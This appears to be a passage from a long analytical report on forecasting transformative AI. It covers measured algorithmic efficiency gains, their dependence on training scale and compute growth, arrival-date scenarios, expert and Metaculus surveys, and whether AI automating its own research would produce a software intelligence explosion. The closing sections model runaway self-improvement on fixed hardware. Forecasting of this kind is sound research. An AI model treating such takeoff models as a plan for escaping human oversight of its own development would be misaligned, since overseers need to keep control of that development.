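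The original version extends the results to about 10²³ FLOP, the level of the long-run trend for notable models in 2025. At that scale, the total gain over an LSTM is 21,400x. The switch to Transformers contributes 846x and the Chinchilla correction nearly 10x. Together, these two scale-dependent changes account for 91% of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude. From 2012 to 2023, the total gain is 6,930x, or 2.23x a year. The revised version lowers that total to 3,360x, or about 2.1x a year.

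Forethought works out how much of this progress would have remained if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The gain from 2017 to 2025 falls from 21,400x to 155x, or from about 3.5x to 1.9x a year. Measured in orders of magnitude, about half of the progress needed bigger training runs. Most of the other half came from the one-time switch to Transformers.

### How reliable is the extrapolation?

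The largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and those on LSTMs used less than 10¹⁷. The result for 10²³ FLOP is therefore at least five orders of magnitude beyond the data.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by raising and lowering the difference between the two values of α by 25%. If the curves still match the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain by 2023 ranges from 485x to 35,860x. The total varies widely, but averaged over 11 years the gain is 1.8x to 2.6x a year. Scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain throughout the range.

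This test relies on the assumptions that both designs keep following the same kind of curve at much larger scales and that the researchers trained the LSTMs about as well as anyone could. Developers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but there is little published work on scaling LSTMs. Better settings for the LSTMs might narrow the gap.

A more serious problem for forecasters is that the researchers didn't directly test data or post-training. They trained every model on the same collection of web text and measured how well it predicted similar text, which can't show how much a model's reasoning or coding would improve with better data. They also left out the training of reasoning models, which mostly came after the period they studied. The results therefore support the view that gains from model design in pre-training depend on scale, but not that algorithmic progress as a whole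 does.

The close match with the earlier 22,000x estimate is also weaker evidence than it looks. Byrnes points out that the paper accounts for nearly all of that gain without including other innovations that should have contributed, such as those that let models handle long documents. He concludes that some of the paper's figures must be slightly wrong.

Some of the omissions could make scale dependence stronger. The paper assigns a fixed gain of 2x to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with scale. One found a gain of 7x at 10²² FLOP, and the other found 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP. Their estimates differ, but neither supports a constant 2x.

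Reasoning training may also depend on scale. It rewards a model for correct answers, so a model that almost never answers correctly has little to learn from. Forethought thinks strong scale dependence is likely here too, but says there is no conclusive evidence.

### Progress compared with what?

If innovations are scale-dependent, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency rises 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at 2x relative to an ordinary Transformer, so by the second measure there is no progress after the first model.

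Forecasters who state the compute requirement in terms of today's algorithms will count part of the effect of compute twice if they measure algorithmic progress against LSTMs and then add growth in compute. Today's models are already Transformers, so their growing advantage over LSTMs doesn't bring them closer to that requirement. The same applies to a requirement stated in terms of 2020 algorithms, such as Cotra's, because developers were already using Transformers by then.

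In the extreme case, all measured algorithmic progress would come from scaling up old innovations. Algorithms would then do nothing to close an 8-OOM compute gap that was estimated assuming today's algorithms. Growth in compute alone would take 14 years to close it at 3.6x a year, or 70 years at 1.3x a year. This case is unrealistic, since researchers keep finding new methods, but it shows how wrong a forecast could be if it relies on a rate of progress measured against an old baseline.

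### A model in which compute drives research

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker focus on the need for experiments in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. To the earlier relation between time horizon and effective compute, they add an equation for how efficiency, A, improves:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

where E is the compute used for experiments, β again measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth of efficiency settles at

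growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

They also assume that compute for experiments and compute for training grow at the same rate. Time-horizon growth is then

growth of time horizon = slope × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where the slope is again the effect of training compute alone. If it stays constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

The model leaves out research labour on the assumption that compute is the main limit on progress. This rules out a software intelligence explosion, so the forecast applies only if the assumption is correct, or until such an explosion begins.

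#### The seven-year delay

To make a forecast, the researchers estimated OpenAI's research and training compute from 2018 to 2025, then extended the estimates to 2030 using the company's spending projections. In this forecast, compute keeps growing at roughly its old pace until about 2028 and then slows. They assume that growth continues at the slower rate after 2030.

If algorithmic progress depends on compute growth and that growth slows, AI systems reach a one-month time horizon at a 50% success rate in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At an 80% success rate, they reach it seven years later than the trend implies. The delay is longer because AI systems can do only shorter tasks at 80% reliability, so they have further to go and more of the remaining progress happens after compute growth slows.

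The exact dates may already be outdated. The forecast starts with the time horizon doubling every seven months, but in April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed a doubling every four to four and a half months. A faster trend makes both dates earlier. It is also some evidence against the model, in which the time horizon's growth speeds up only if compute growth speeds up or the slope rises.

#### What the researchers tested

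Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tested whether the slope is constant by comparing models of different sizes in two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A single slope fitted both families well, with an R² of 0.91, or 0.95 after adjusting for how well each model's compute was split between parameters and data.

But this supports only part of the model. It shows that time horizons rise fairly steadily with training compute when the algorithms stay the same, but not that a slowdown in compute would slow research. Historical data can't show that either, because compute and time horizons both grew steadily over the period. A model in which algorithms improve at a fixed rate regardless of compute would fit equally well.

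The slope also seemed to flatten slightly for the largest models. When the researchers allowed for this, the delay to a one-week horizon at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven. This evidence is weak because it comes from only two families of models, but it suggests that the main forecast could understate the delay.

Adding research staff to the model made less difference. Based on estimates for OpenAI, and assuming staff numbers keep growing 1.6x a year, halving compute growth cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The figure stays high partly because training compute also raises the time horizon directly.

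METR expected a milder effect. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time-horizon measure, predicts that limits on compute will slow the trend somewhat, but that developers will partly compensate by investing more in algorithms.

### Progress without much more compute

The best evidence against a strict link between compute growth and algorithmic progress is the improvement Ho noted over roughly the course of 2025, when training compute grew little. If most progress came from using old innovations at larger scale, progress should have slowed sharply. He thinks better data is a likelier explanation, though better data could also help more at larger scale.

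The events of 2025 are stronger evidence against scale dependence than against Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model, in which progress depends on experiments, because a company can keep its training runs about the same size while using much more compute to test new methods. In one calculation, they assume that training takes only a tenth of total research and training compute.

According to Ho, the best argument that better data drives algorithmic progress comes from Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers used to train on raw web text, but now they filter it heavily and add synthetic text aimed at the skills they want models to learn. They also spend a lot on data. Ho reports that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had over $1 billion in revenue by August 2025.

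Millidge also thinks that algorithms in the narrower sense had begun to contribute more by 2025, partly because reinforcement learning had started to work on language models. But he thinks reinforcement learning started to work partly because the models had become good enough to earn some reward. That progress may have depended on earlier growth in compute, even if it didn't need further growth at the time.

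#### A direct test of data

*pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, compared the contributions of data and model design. The researchers combined publicly known training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same period. They trained small models with each combination, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

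At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. These gains didn't depend on growth in compute, because the comparison held compute fixed. Together, however, they raised efficiency by only 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years, much less than the 44x that multiplying them would give. This is close to the slow rates for small models in the GPT-2 contest and Byrnes's nanochat example.

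Better data might also help large models less than small ones. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one may learn more from a bigger, messier collection than from training repeatedly on a small, clean one. But some of the newer recipes mainly prevent failures in large training runs, so a small experiment would miss most of their value. The experiment shows that algorithmic progress can continue without more compute, but it doesn't show how fast that progress would be at the frontier.

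### What a slowdown would do to the arrival date

The evidence is consistent with a partial link. To see how much its strength matters, let p be the share of efficiency growth, in OOMs, that rises and falls with compute growth. If compute growth changes from h to h′, efficiency growth changes from a to

a′ = a × (1 − p + p × h′/h)

The wait is then D / (h′ + a′), as in the earlier formula. Algorithmic progress continues at its original rate when p is 0 and slows in proportion to compute growth when p is 1.

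If compute growth falls from 3.6x to 1.3x a year, the number of OOMs added each year falls to about a fifth of what it was. If p is 1, efficiency growth therefore drops from 10x to 1.6x a year. The table shows how long it would take to close a gap of 8 OOMs if compute growth slows immediately.

| Efficiency growth before the slowdown | Years if compute doesn't slow | Years if p = 0 | Years if p = 0.5 | Years if p = 1 |
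|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x a year | 9.3 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 45.6 |
| 10x a year | 5.1 | 7.2 | 11.2 | 25.1 |
| 50x a year | 3.5 | 4.4 | 7.0 | 17.3 |

If algorithmic progress is 10x a year, the slowdown in compute growth adds about two years if algorithmic progress is unaffected and 20 if it slows in proportion. How strongly algorithmic progress depends on compute growth therefore matters more here than whether the rate is 10x or 50x a year. A high measured rate does much less to offset a slowdown if it depended on rapid growth in compute.

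The wait grows faster as the link gets stronger. Going from no link to p = 0.5 adds four years, and going from 0.5 to 1 adds another 14. A forecaster who thinks the link is partial should therefore expect a wait much closer to the 7 years with no link than to the 25 years at p = 1.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model, in the version that includes staff, gives one estimate of a partial link. With their values, the same compute slowdown cuts efficiency growth, measured in OOMs, by about 46%. If efficiency was growing 10x a year before the slowdown, the wait would be about 12 years. This assumes that staff numbers keep growing 1.6x a year throughout, to almost 300 times their starting level. If hiring slowed and AI didn't take over the work, the wait would be longer.

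#### The slowdown would take time to arrive

The 25-year figure assumes that algorithmic progress slows as soon as compute growth does. Progress could slow that quickly if algorithmic gains depend on the scale of training runs, because the gains would stop growing when the runs did. Slower compute growth would affect research more gradually, since researchers would still have all the compute they had before. In Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's equation, with λ set to 1 and β chosen to match efficiency growth of 10x a year, the wait falls from 25 years to about 21.

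Compute growth may also continue for several years. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) suggested that it might slow by around 2029, as investment or chip-making capacity runs short, and that AI progress might slow two or three years later. Suppose compute growth slowed after three more years, as in the earlier example, and algorithmic progress slowed in full proportion. The wait would lengthen from 6 years to about 13 if efficiency grew 10x a year at first, but only from 3.7 years to 5.7 if it grew 50x.

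## Which conclusions about arrival dates hold across the plausible range?

Transformative AI will probably arrive this century whether algorithms improve 2x or 50x a year, and nobody can rule out its arrival by the early 2030s. Common forecasts that put the central date after 2050 are weaker because they need pessimistic assumptions about more than the rate of algorithmic progress. No particular year has good support either, though forecasts often name one.

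### Testing four conclusions

We start the test at the end of 2026 and assume that training compute grows 3.6x a year for three years and 1.3x a year after that, as in the earlier slowdown example. We also assume that algorithms can gain at most 5 more OOMs. For the first three conclusions, the table shows the largest gap that developers would close by the stated date. For the last, it shows the year in which they would close a gap of 8 OOMs.

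| Conclusion | At 2x a year | At 50x a year | Does it hold? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival by 2100 is likely | 14.8 OOMs | 14.8 OOMs | Yes | Low limits on both compute and algorithms, or an obstacle that compute can't remove |
| Arrival by the end of 2032 can't be excluded | 3.8 OOMs | 7.0 OOMs | Yes | Near-certainty that the gap is larger, or that another obstacle will last |
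| The central date is after 2050 | 9.1 OOMs | 9.1 OOMs | Not for a gap of 8 OOMs | A larger gap, a lower ceiling, or algorithms that slow along with compute |
| A particular year is well supported | 2043 | 2041, or 2030 without a ceiling | No | Good measurements of the gap, the rate and the ceiling |

The rate of algorithmic progress matters a great deal to forecasts for 2032 but not to those for 2050 or 2100. Algorithms reach the ceiling in 2029 if they improve 50x a year, and in 2043 if they improve 2x a year. After 2043, the total gain is the same at either rate, and the arrival date depends on the gap, the ceiling and the growth of compute. Better measurements of algorithmic progress would therefore improve forecasts for the next ten years much more than forecasts for the second half of the century.

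**Arrival this century.** Almost no forecaster has proposed a gap as large as 14.8 OOMs. Even Cotra's evolution anchor, with a median of 10⁴¹ FLOP, is only 14 OOMs above a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Arrival this century would be unlikely only if growth hit its limits early. For example, if compute could grow by only 4 more OOMs and algorithms by 2, developers would never close an 8-OOM gap, however fast algorithms improved at first.

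Slow growth in spending probably isn't enough on its own. With the XPT superforecasters' pessimistic inputs, Cotra's model still gives a 61% chance that the necessary compute becomes affordable by 2100, according to Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

A shortage of suitable training data is a more serious threat, because more compute might not fix it. In the comments on Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, one reader argued that language models were a lucky case because people had already written the text they learn from. Another replied that money can usually buy data, and that a company spending $10 billion on a training run could spend $1 billion to pay 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year for five years. The first reader doubted that this would work for the hardest tasks. But the shortage would have to last more than 70 years to prevent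 arrival this century.

**Arrival by the early 2030s.** If algorithms improve 2x a year, developers would gain 3.8 OOMs of effective compute by the end of 2032, so AGI would arrive by then only if the remaining gap is fairly small. Some forecasters think it is. Aschenbrenner, for example, thought AGI would need 4.5 to 6 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-4. If the largest run of 2026 used 10²⁷ FLOP and algorithms have improved 2x a year since GPT-4, developers have already covered about 2.7 of those OOMs, leaving about 1.8 to 3.3.

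A forecaster who excludes early arrival would have to be nearly certain that Aschenbrenner's estimate is much too low, or that something besides compute will hold AI back for six years. Cotra expected her model to overstate the chance of arrival in the very near term, because data, testing and regulatory compliance take time. These delays are a good reason to lower the probability of early arrival, but not to set it near zero.

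**A central date after 2050 requires changing the table's assumptions.** Under those assumptions, an 8-OOM gap closes in the early 2040s at both ends of the range. Davidson's median requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP in 2020 algorithms gives about 2041 at 2x a year. Lowering the ceiling on algorithmic gains from 5 OOMs to 3, or widening the gap from 8 OOMs to 10, would move the date to 2059 at any rate in the range. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to compute growth, the date would be about 2060 at 2x a year but still 2041 at 50x.

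All these late dates also require compute growth to slow. If it stayed at 3.6x a year, the gap would close before 2040 in every case. But ten more years of such growth would be very hard to pay for, so late dates deserve significant probability. A forecaster should treat a late date as the central expectation only if they think it more likely than not that compute growth slows and at least one of the other problems also occurs.

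Other inputs can outweigh the rate of algorithmic progress. In *Biological Anchors* (2022), his first review of Cotra's forecast, Scott Alexander used a shorter halving time than Cotra did, 1.5 years, but also assumed less spending and slower falls in chip prices. Together, these changes moved the median from 2052 to about 2065.

### Karnofsky's bounds

In 2021, Karnofsky argued that Cotra's model was useful for setting bounds on the arrival date, though not for pinpointing it. He accepted many criticisms of the model. It treats compute as the only major obstacle and is based on one enormous training run, which he thought was an unlikely way for transformative AI to arrive. It also leaves out problems that could cause long delays and breakthroughs that could make brute-force training unnecessary.

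He argued that a shortage of compute would eventually stop being a good reason to expect failure. According to the model, developers could afford by 2060 to train systems ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take huge amounts of computation to attempt once. By 2100, they could afford as much computation as all animals in history have performed. They would also have had 40 or 80 years, respectively, to solve the other problems. He turned this argument into probabilities and gave the range of views he could sympathise with.

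| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he found reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes similar reasoning from Cotra's report. Once one route to transformative AI is affordable, somebody may take it or find a cheaper one. The model therefore gives a "soft upper bound" on the date, if the first route would work.

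Later evidence supports the lower ends of his ranges. Every rate from 2x to 50x is faster than Cotra assumed, so the same training runs become affordable sooner. A probability below 10% for 2036 or below 25% for 2060 is harder to defend now than in 2021.

The upper ends of Karnofsky's ranges have held up less well. He put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 at no more than 50% because every argument for such an early date seemed to depend on several uncertain things going right. But efficiency growth of 10x a year would close an 8-OOM gap by about the end of 2032 on the slowing path for compute, if algorithms have no ceiling. He stayed at or below 75% for 2060 partly because transformative AI didn't "feel around the corner", and many forecasters now think it is. Neither change proves that higher probabilities are right, but a forecaster could reasonably hold them, which Karnofsky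 doubted.

### Can a rate describe a change of paradigm?

In December 2021, Yudkowsky objected that developers would reach AGI with new methods that Cotra's calculation didn't cover. If so, her compute requirement might be for a system that nobody ever builds.

Yudkowsky tested her approach on the past, in a passage that *Biological Anchors* quotes. If the compute needed for a task halves every two to three years, 2006 methods should have been able to play Go at a professional level with only 8 to 16 times as much computing power as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. He thought this was absurd.

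Even at a faster rate of 2x a year, ten years of progress would be equal to about 1,000 times the compute, and the older methods might not have matched AlphaGo with that much either. Mark Xu, in a reply that Alexander quotes, suggested that each method improves with more compute only up to a limit, and that a new method mainly raises the limit. The new method's efficiency gain over the old one may be modest on small tasks but practically infinite on large ones.

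In chess, for example, Paul Christiano estimates that a team with modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship using about 50 times less computing power than the actual winner. Over 20 years, that is a gain of only about 1.2x a year. The gain is far larger when measured at the standard of 2015, which the old software couldn't realistically have reached with any amount of computing power. Forecasting AGI requires measuring the gain at AGI's level of performance, which nobody can do yet.

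Yudkowsky is therefore right that a single rate can't represent a change of paradigm. Whether this makes AI arrive earlier is less clear. Karnofsky replies that Cotra had allowed for other routes, and that nobody should confidently expect a new paradigm to dominate by 2040. By then, deep learning had produced most breakthroughs for nearly a decade. Paradigms may have changed more often before 2012, but probably because the field was making less progress.

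Yudkowsky also doubted the soft upper bound, because the compute-heavy route might not work at all. He suspected that a GPT-style model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Systems have since gone well past that level, though they also used new training methods, so their progress doesn't refute his exact claim. It does make it less likely that deep learning will stall early.

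In a 2022 review, Alexander said that a change of paradigm could delay AI. If deep learning can't produce AGI, the world may have to wait decades for the right idea. The new method might also need more compute, just as deep learning needed more than earlier forecasters imagined. Hans Moravec, for example, predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in about 2010. He was nearly right about hardware but could not have known how much compute training would take.

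Alexander was more persuaded by Carl Shulman's view that researchers tend to find new paradigms once they have enough compute to experiment with them. If Shulman is right, compute growth partly predicts paradigm changes too, and a slowdown in that growth would delay them.

In his 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander restates Yudkowsky's argument that either deep learning pays off quickly or it is slow enough that researchers invent something better first. Both possibilities lead to a date before 2050, and Alexander thinks the first is happening. The argument leaves out a third possibility, in which deep learning stalls and its replacement takes a long time to find. That possibility is probably the strongest argument for a date after 2050, and it barely depends on whether algorithms now improve 2x or 50x a year.

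### Forecasts that don't use effective compute

Surveys provide a partial check because respondents don't have to accept a compute requirement. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey from April and May of that year. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

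The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including it gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and moves the experts' median to roughly 2057, though these figures are approximate because they combine separate medians. Expert opinion may therefore not fit Alexander's claim that dates after 2050 now come mainly from people who expect the current paradigm to fail.

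Part of the explanation is the definition, which requires the AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system could transform the economy without meeting that standard.

Definitions also had a large effect in the XPT. Hadshar reports that superforecasters gave a median date of 2060 for "advanced AI", a system that passes four specific tests. In a follow-up survey a few months later, their median probability of AGI by 2070 was only 13%. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation.

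#### Do the experts' reasons concern efficiency?

The 2026 survey summary contains no forecast of algorithmic efficiency. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) says members wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their forecasts in the first three surveys, so some may have considered algorithmic efficiency. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* instead highlights a financial disagreement from the fourth survey. Some forecasters thought high valuations and data-centre construction were signs of a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenues dramatically.

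The experts seem to expect a slowdown. When the 2026 survey opened, the best AI system could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability. The median expert expected eight-hour tasks by 2030, which implies that this time horizon would take at least 18 months to double. Kokotajlo and Lifland were assuming it would double every 4 to 4.5 months. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a system with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, close to the experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of the year.

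Recent forecasting errors are a reason to suspect that the experts' AGI date is too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. Experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. However, 18 months of results on near-term questions are limited evidence about a date decades away.

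#### Metaculus

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, collects predictions that anyone can revise. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) sets a lower standard than the XPT does for advanced AI. Its median forecast moved later between August 2025 and June 2026 but has since moved most of the way back.

| Date of forecast | Median | Middle half of the distribution |
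|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, February 2025 | October 2027 | December 2025 to March 2032 |
| Metaculus, August 2025 | April 2027 | January 2026 to June 2030 |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | June 2028 | November 2026 to March 2032 |
| Metaculus, later in 2026 | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |

The medians differ by 14 months, but the middle half of each distribution covers more than three years, so the forecasters don't strongly favor any one year even for this modest standard. The median for a more demanding "general AI system" moved from July 2032 in the first forecast to November 2030 in the last.

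The reasons listed on the question's page have little to do with efficiency. In October 2025, its five "key factors" were a war over Taiwan, more reliable AI agents, delays to power and chip supplies, contracts for computing capacity, and a joke, which had the second-highest number of votes. Forecasters may have had better reasons that they didn't list, but nothing suggests that a new estimate of algorithmic progress caused the changes.

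#### Why agreement on a year is weak evidence

In 2022, several methods seemed to agree on a date around 2050. *Biological Anchors* notes that four of Cotra's six anchors gave dates within 20 years of 2050, and that the median Metaculus forecast was 2052. Yudkowsky suspected that forecasters simply favoured dates about 30 years away. Karnofsky replied that the historical data didn't fit that pattern closely, and that "a few decades" had been a good answer for the past few decades. Many of those forecasts have since moved much earlier, so their agreement was poor evidence for 2050.

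Forecasters still tend to revise their dates in the same direction at around the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) reports that they moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in the first months of 2026. In November 2026, a METR report on progress inside Anthropic led several prominent forecasters to shorten their timelines again.

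*Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on those changes, puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. It describes even superintelligence that year as a realistic possibility, but one that shouldn't be treated as the baseline. Small differences in how fast progress accelerates can move the date a lot, so the commentary advises against any plan that depends on the crucial events happening, or not happening, in 2027.

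## Can measured efficiency growth show whether a software intelligence explosion would occur?

Measured efficiency growth can't show on its own whether a software intelligence explosion would occur. In the standard model, AI systems that do their own software research keep accelerating if r, the returns to software R&D, is greater than 1. Researchers usually estimate r by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research input, and the working range for efficiency growth, 2x to 50x a year, gives values of r both above and below 1. Even a precise growth rate wouldn't show how much of the past gain came from research and how much from growth in computing power.

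### Where the threshold comes from

The standard model of research comes from the economist Charles Jones, who devised it in 1995 to explain productivity growth. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is software efficiency, I is research input per year, and θ is a constant. As before, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. λ measures how much adding research at any one time speeds up progress, and it is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way. The returns to research are r = λ/β.

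Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, a case that Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* works through. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so I is proportional to A. Substituting this into the equation gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, r is above 1, and each gain in efficiency makes the next one come faster. In the equation, efficiency then becomes infinite in a finite time. If r is below 1, growth slows as efficiency rises, and if r is exactly 1, efficiency grows at a constant rate.

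Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, successive doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, successive doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency would become infinite after eight months, though real systems would reach physical limits first.

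The threshold at r = 1 concerns only whether progress keeps accelerating without more hardware. When r is below 1, AI can still speed up research a great deal, but the speedup fades. Two researchers writing for METR (2026) complain that people define "recursive self-improvement" very differently, which has caused a lot of confusion.

### How an error in the rate passes into r

If efficiency and research input both grow at steady rates, the right-hand side of Jones's equation must stay constant. That requires β times the growth of efficiency to equal λ times the growth of input, so

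r = ln(yearly efficiency factor) / ln(yearly input factor)

On a steady path, r is therefore above 1 exactly when efficiency grows faster than research input. If a study overstates efficiency growth (in orders of magnitude) by 10%, it overstates r by 10%. Arrival dates are less sensitive to this error.

If efficiency growth of 3x a year implies an r of 1.2, close to the 1.25 in Davidson's takeoff model, then research input must be growing about 2.5x a year. The table uses 2.5x in its middle column and shows the size of the effect if input actually grew more slowly or more quickly.

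| Efficiency growth per year | r if input grows 1.5x | r if input grows 2.5x | r if input grows 4x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.7 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 3x | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.79 |
| 10x | 5.7 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 50x | 9.6 | 4.3 | 2.8 |

With input growing 2.5x a year, the threshold for accelerating progress is also 2.5x, near the bottom of the working range. Most of the range implies acceleration, but the low end, which is supported by fairly good evidence, does not. The revised confidence interval for the 2024 pre-training estimate, 1.5x to 64x a year, would give an r from 0.4 to 4.5.

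Errors in measuring research input have the opposite effect, so a study that overstates input growth will underestimate r. Input is hard to measure because researchers have to decide whose work counts. As Erdil and colleagues point out, a narrow count of people in a new field often grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from a smaller base. Leading AI companies also use ideas from universities, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly. Including universities would reduce measured input growth and raise the estimate of r. But counting only people leaves out the growth in computing power for experiments, and including it would probably lower the estimate.

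### What the estimates show

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for five kinds of software. The table's interval for chess is approximate and is based on the estimate's standard error.

| Software | Efficiency growth per year | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (the Stockfish program) | 1.6x | 0.83 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 2.5x | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.1x | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
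| Solvers for logic problems (SAT) | 1.4x | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1.1x | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

Fast efficiency growth doesn't by itself mean a high r. Logic solvers improved more slowly than computer vision but have the highest estimated r, because the number of people publishing on them grew even more slowly.

Chess has by far the best data. Developers of the chess engine Stockfish measure how each new version affects its playing strength, which gave the researchers 255 data points on efficiency. The researchers measured research input by the number of tests the developers ran each day on proposed changes. Dividing the growth of efficiency (55% a year) by the growth of testing (23%) gives an r of 2.4, but fitting the full equation to the data gives 0.83. The simple ratio is reliable when both quantities grow steadily, which they didn't in chess. If the ratio overstated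 r for AI by a similar factor, correcting an estimate of 2.5 would reduce it to about 0.9.

The other four estimates can't reveal such an error, because each rests on a single average rate of efficiency growth. The researchers started with a wide range for r, 0.03 to 37.5, and used only that rate to narrow it. They measured input by counting the people who had published papers on the subject. For logic solvers, even the efficiency figure is a guess, based on a statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware and on the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

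These studies also measure something different from what the condition requires. The number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run depends on how much compute each one uses, but the vision estimate concerns the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement learning estimate concerns the amount of experience a system needs. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether research yields similar returns in training efficiency and running efficiency, and that a proper estimate would include both. Tadepalli's estimate for 2026, which mainly covers running efficiency, is 2.5x a year. With input growing 2.5x, that puts r at almost exactly 1.

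Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's two estimates of r for language models fall on opposite sides of the threshold of 1 because they measure research input differently. Counting papers as the input gave a central value above 1, higher than the one for computer vision. The other estimate used input at OpenAI, where they estimated that computing power grew about 3.7x a year and staff about 2.3x. They gave computing power two thirds of the weight, based on its share of research spending. Combined input therefore grew about 3.2x a year, so efficiency growth of 3x a year implies an r just under 1.

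#### Adjusting for what efficiency leaves out

Eth and Davidson start from these estimates, giving computer vision more weight than the other four. They think r could be up to twice as high once it includes improvements that multiply the gains from better training, such as post-training and methods that let a model think faster. They consider another doubling plausible to account for new capabilities, which measures of efficiency don't fully capture. Their best guess after these adjustments is an r of about 1 to 4, which they then reduce to about 0.5 to 2 because automated researchers on fixed hardware would lack the growing supply of computing power that past researchers had.

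All of these adjustments are judgements, and the one for post-training overlaps with newer estimates of algorithmic progress. Ho's guess of 10x a year includes post-training, and using it instead of 3x already multiplies r by about 2.1. A forecaster who starts from 10x and then doubles r for post-training counts much of the same progress twice.

Capability also matters because an explosion could come from smarter AI researchers, not just more of them. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinite copies of GPT-2 would arguably achieve little. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, nine economists therefore add two terms to the condition. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

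r × (rise in research effort per point of capability) × (points of capability per unit of log efficiency) > 1

They measure capability with Epoch AI's index and put the last term at about 6.5. The condition then holds if one more point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%. For example, Anthropic would meet it if replacing Claude Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive. A rough calculation from the past two years of progress suggests the real gain is smaller.

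These numbers imply an r of about 1. If r were 2, a gain of 7% or 8% would be enough, so the rate of efficiency growth still matters. However, an error in that rate could partly cancel out if researchers estimated the rate and the last term from the same data. When compute explains less of the rise in capability, measured efficiency growth is faster, but each gain in efficiency adds less capability. Measurements of efficiency cannot show the effect of better AI on research effort, which could rise sharply once AI no longer has to wait for people.

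### If growing compute produced part of the gain

Existing estimates of r could be too high because they come from a period when computing power grew quickly, a source of progress that would disappear on fixed hardware. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* explains that the estimates may attribute to research gains that rising compute produced or made possible. For example, the Transformer's advantage over older designs grew with training compute in Gundlach's experiments.

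A simple correction is to multiply r by the share of efficiency growth that would have happened without larger training runs. The table applies this correction to the earlier example, in which research input grows 2.5x a year.

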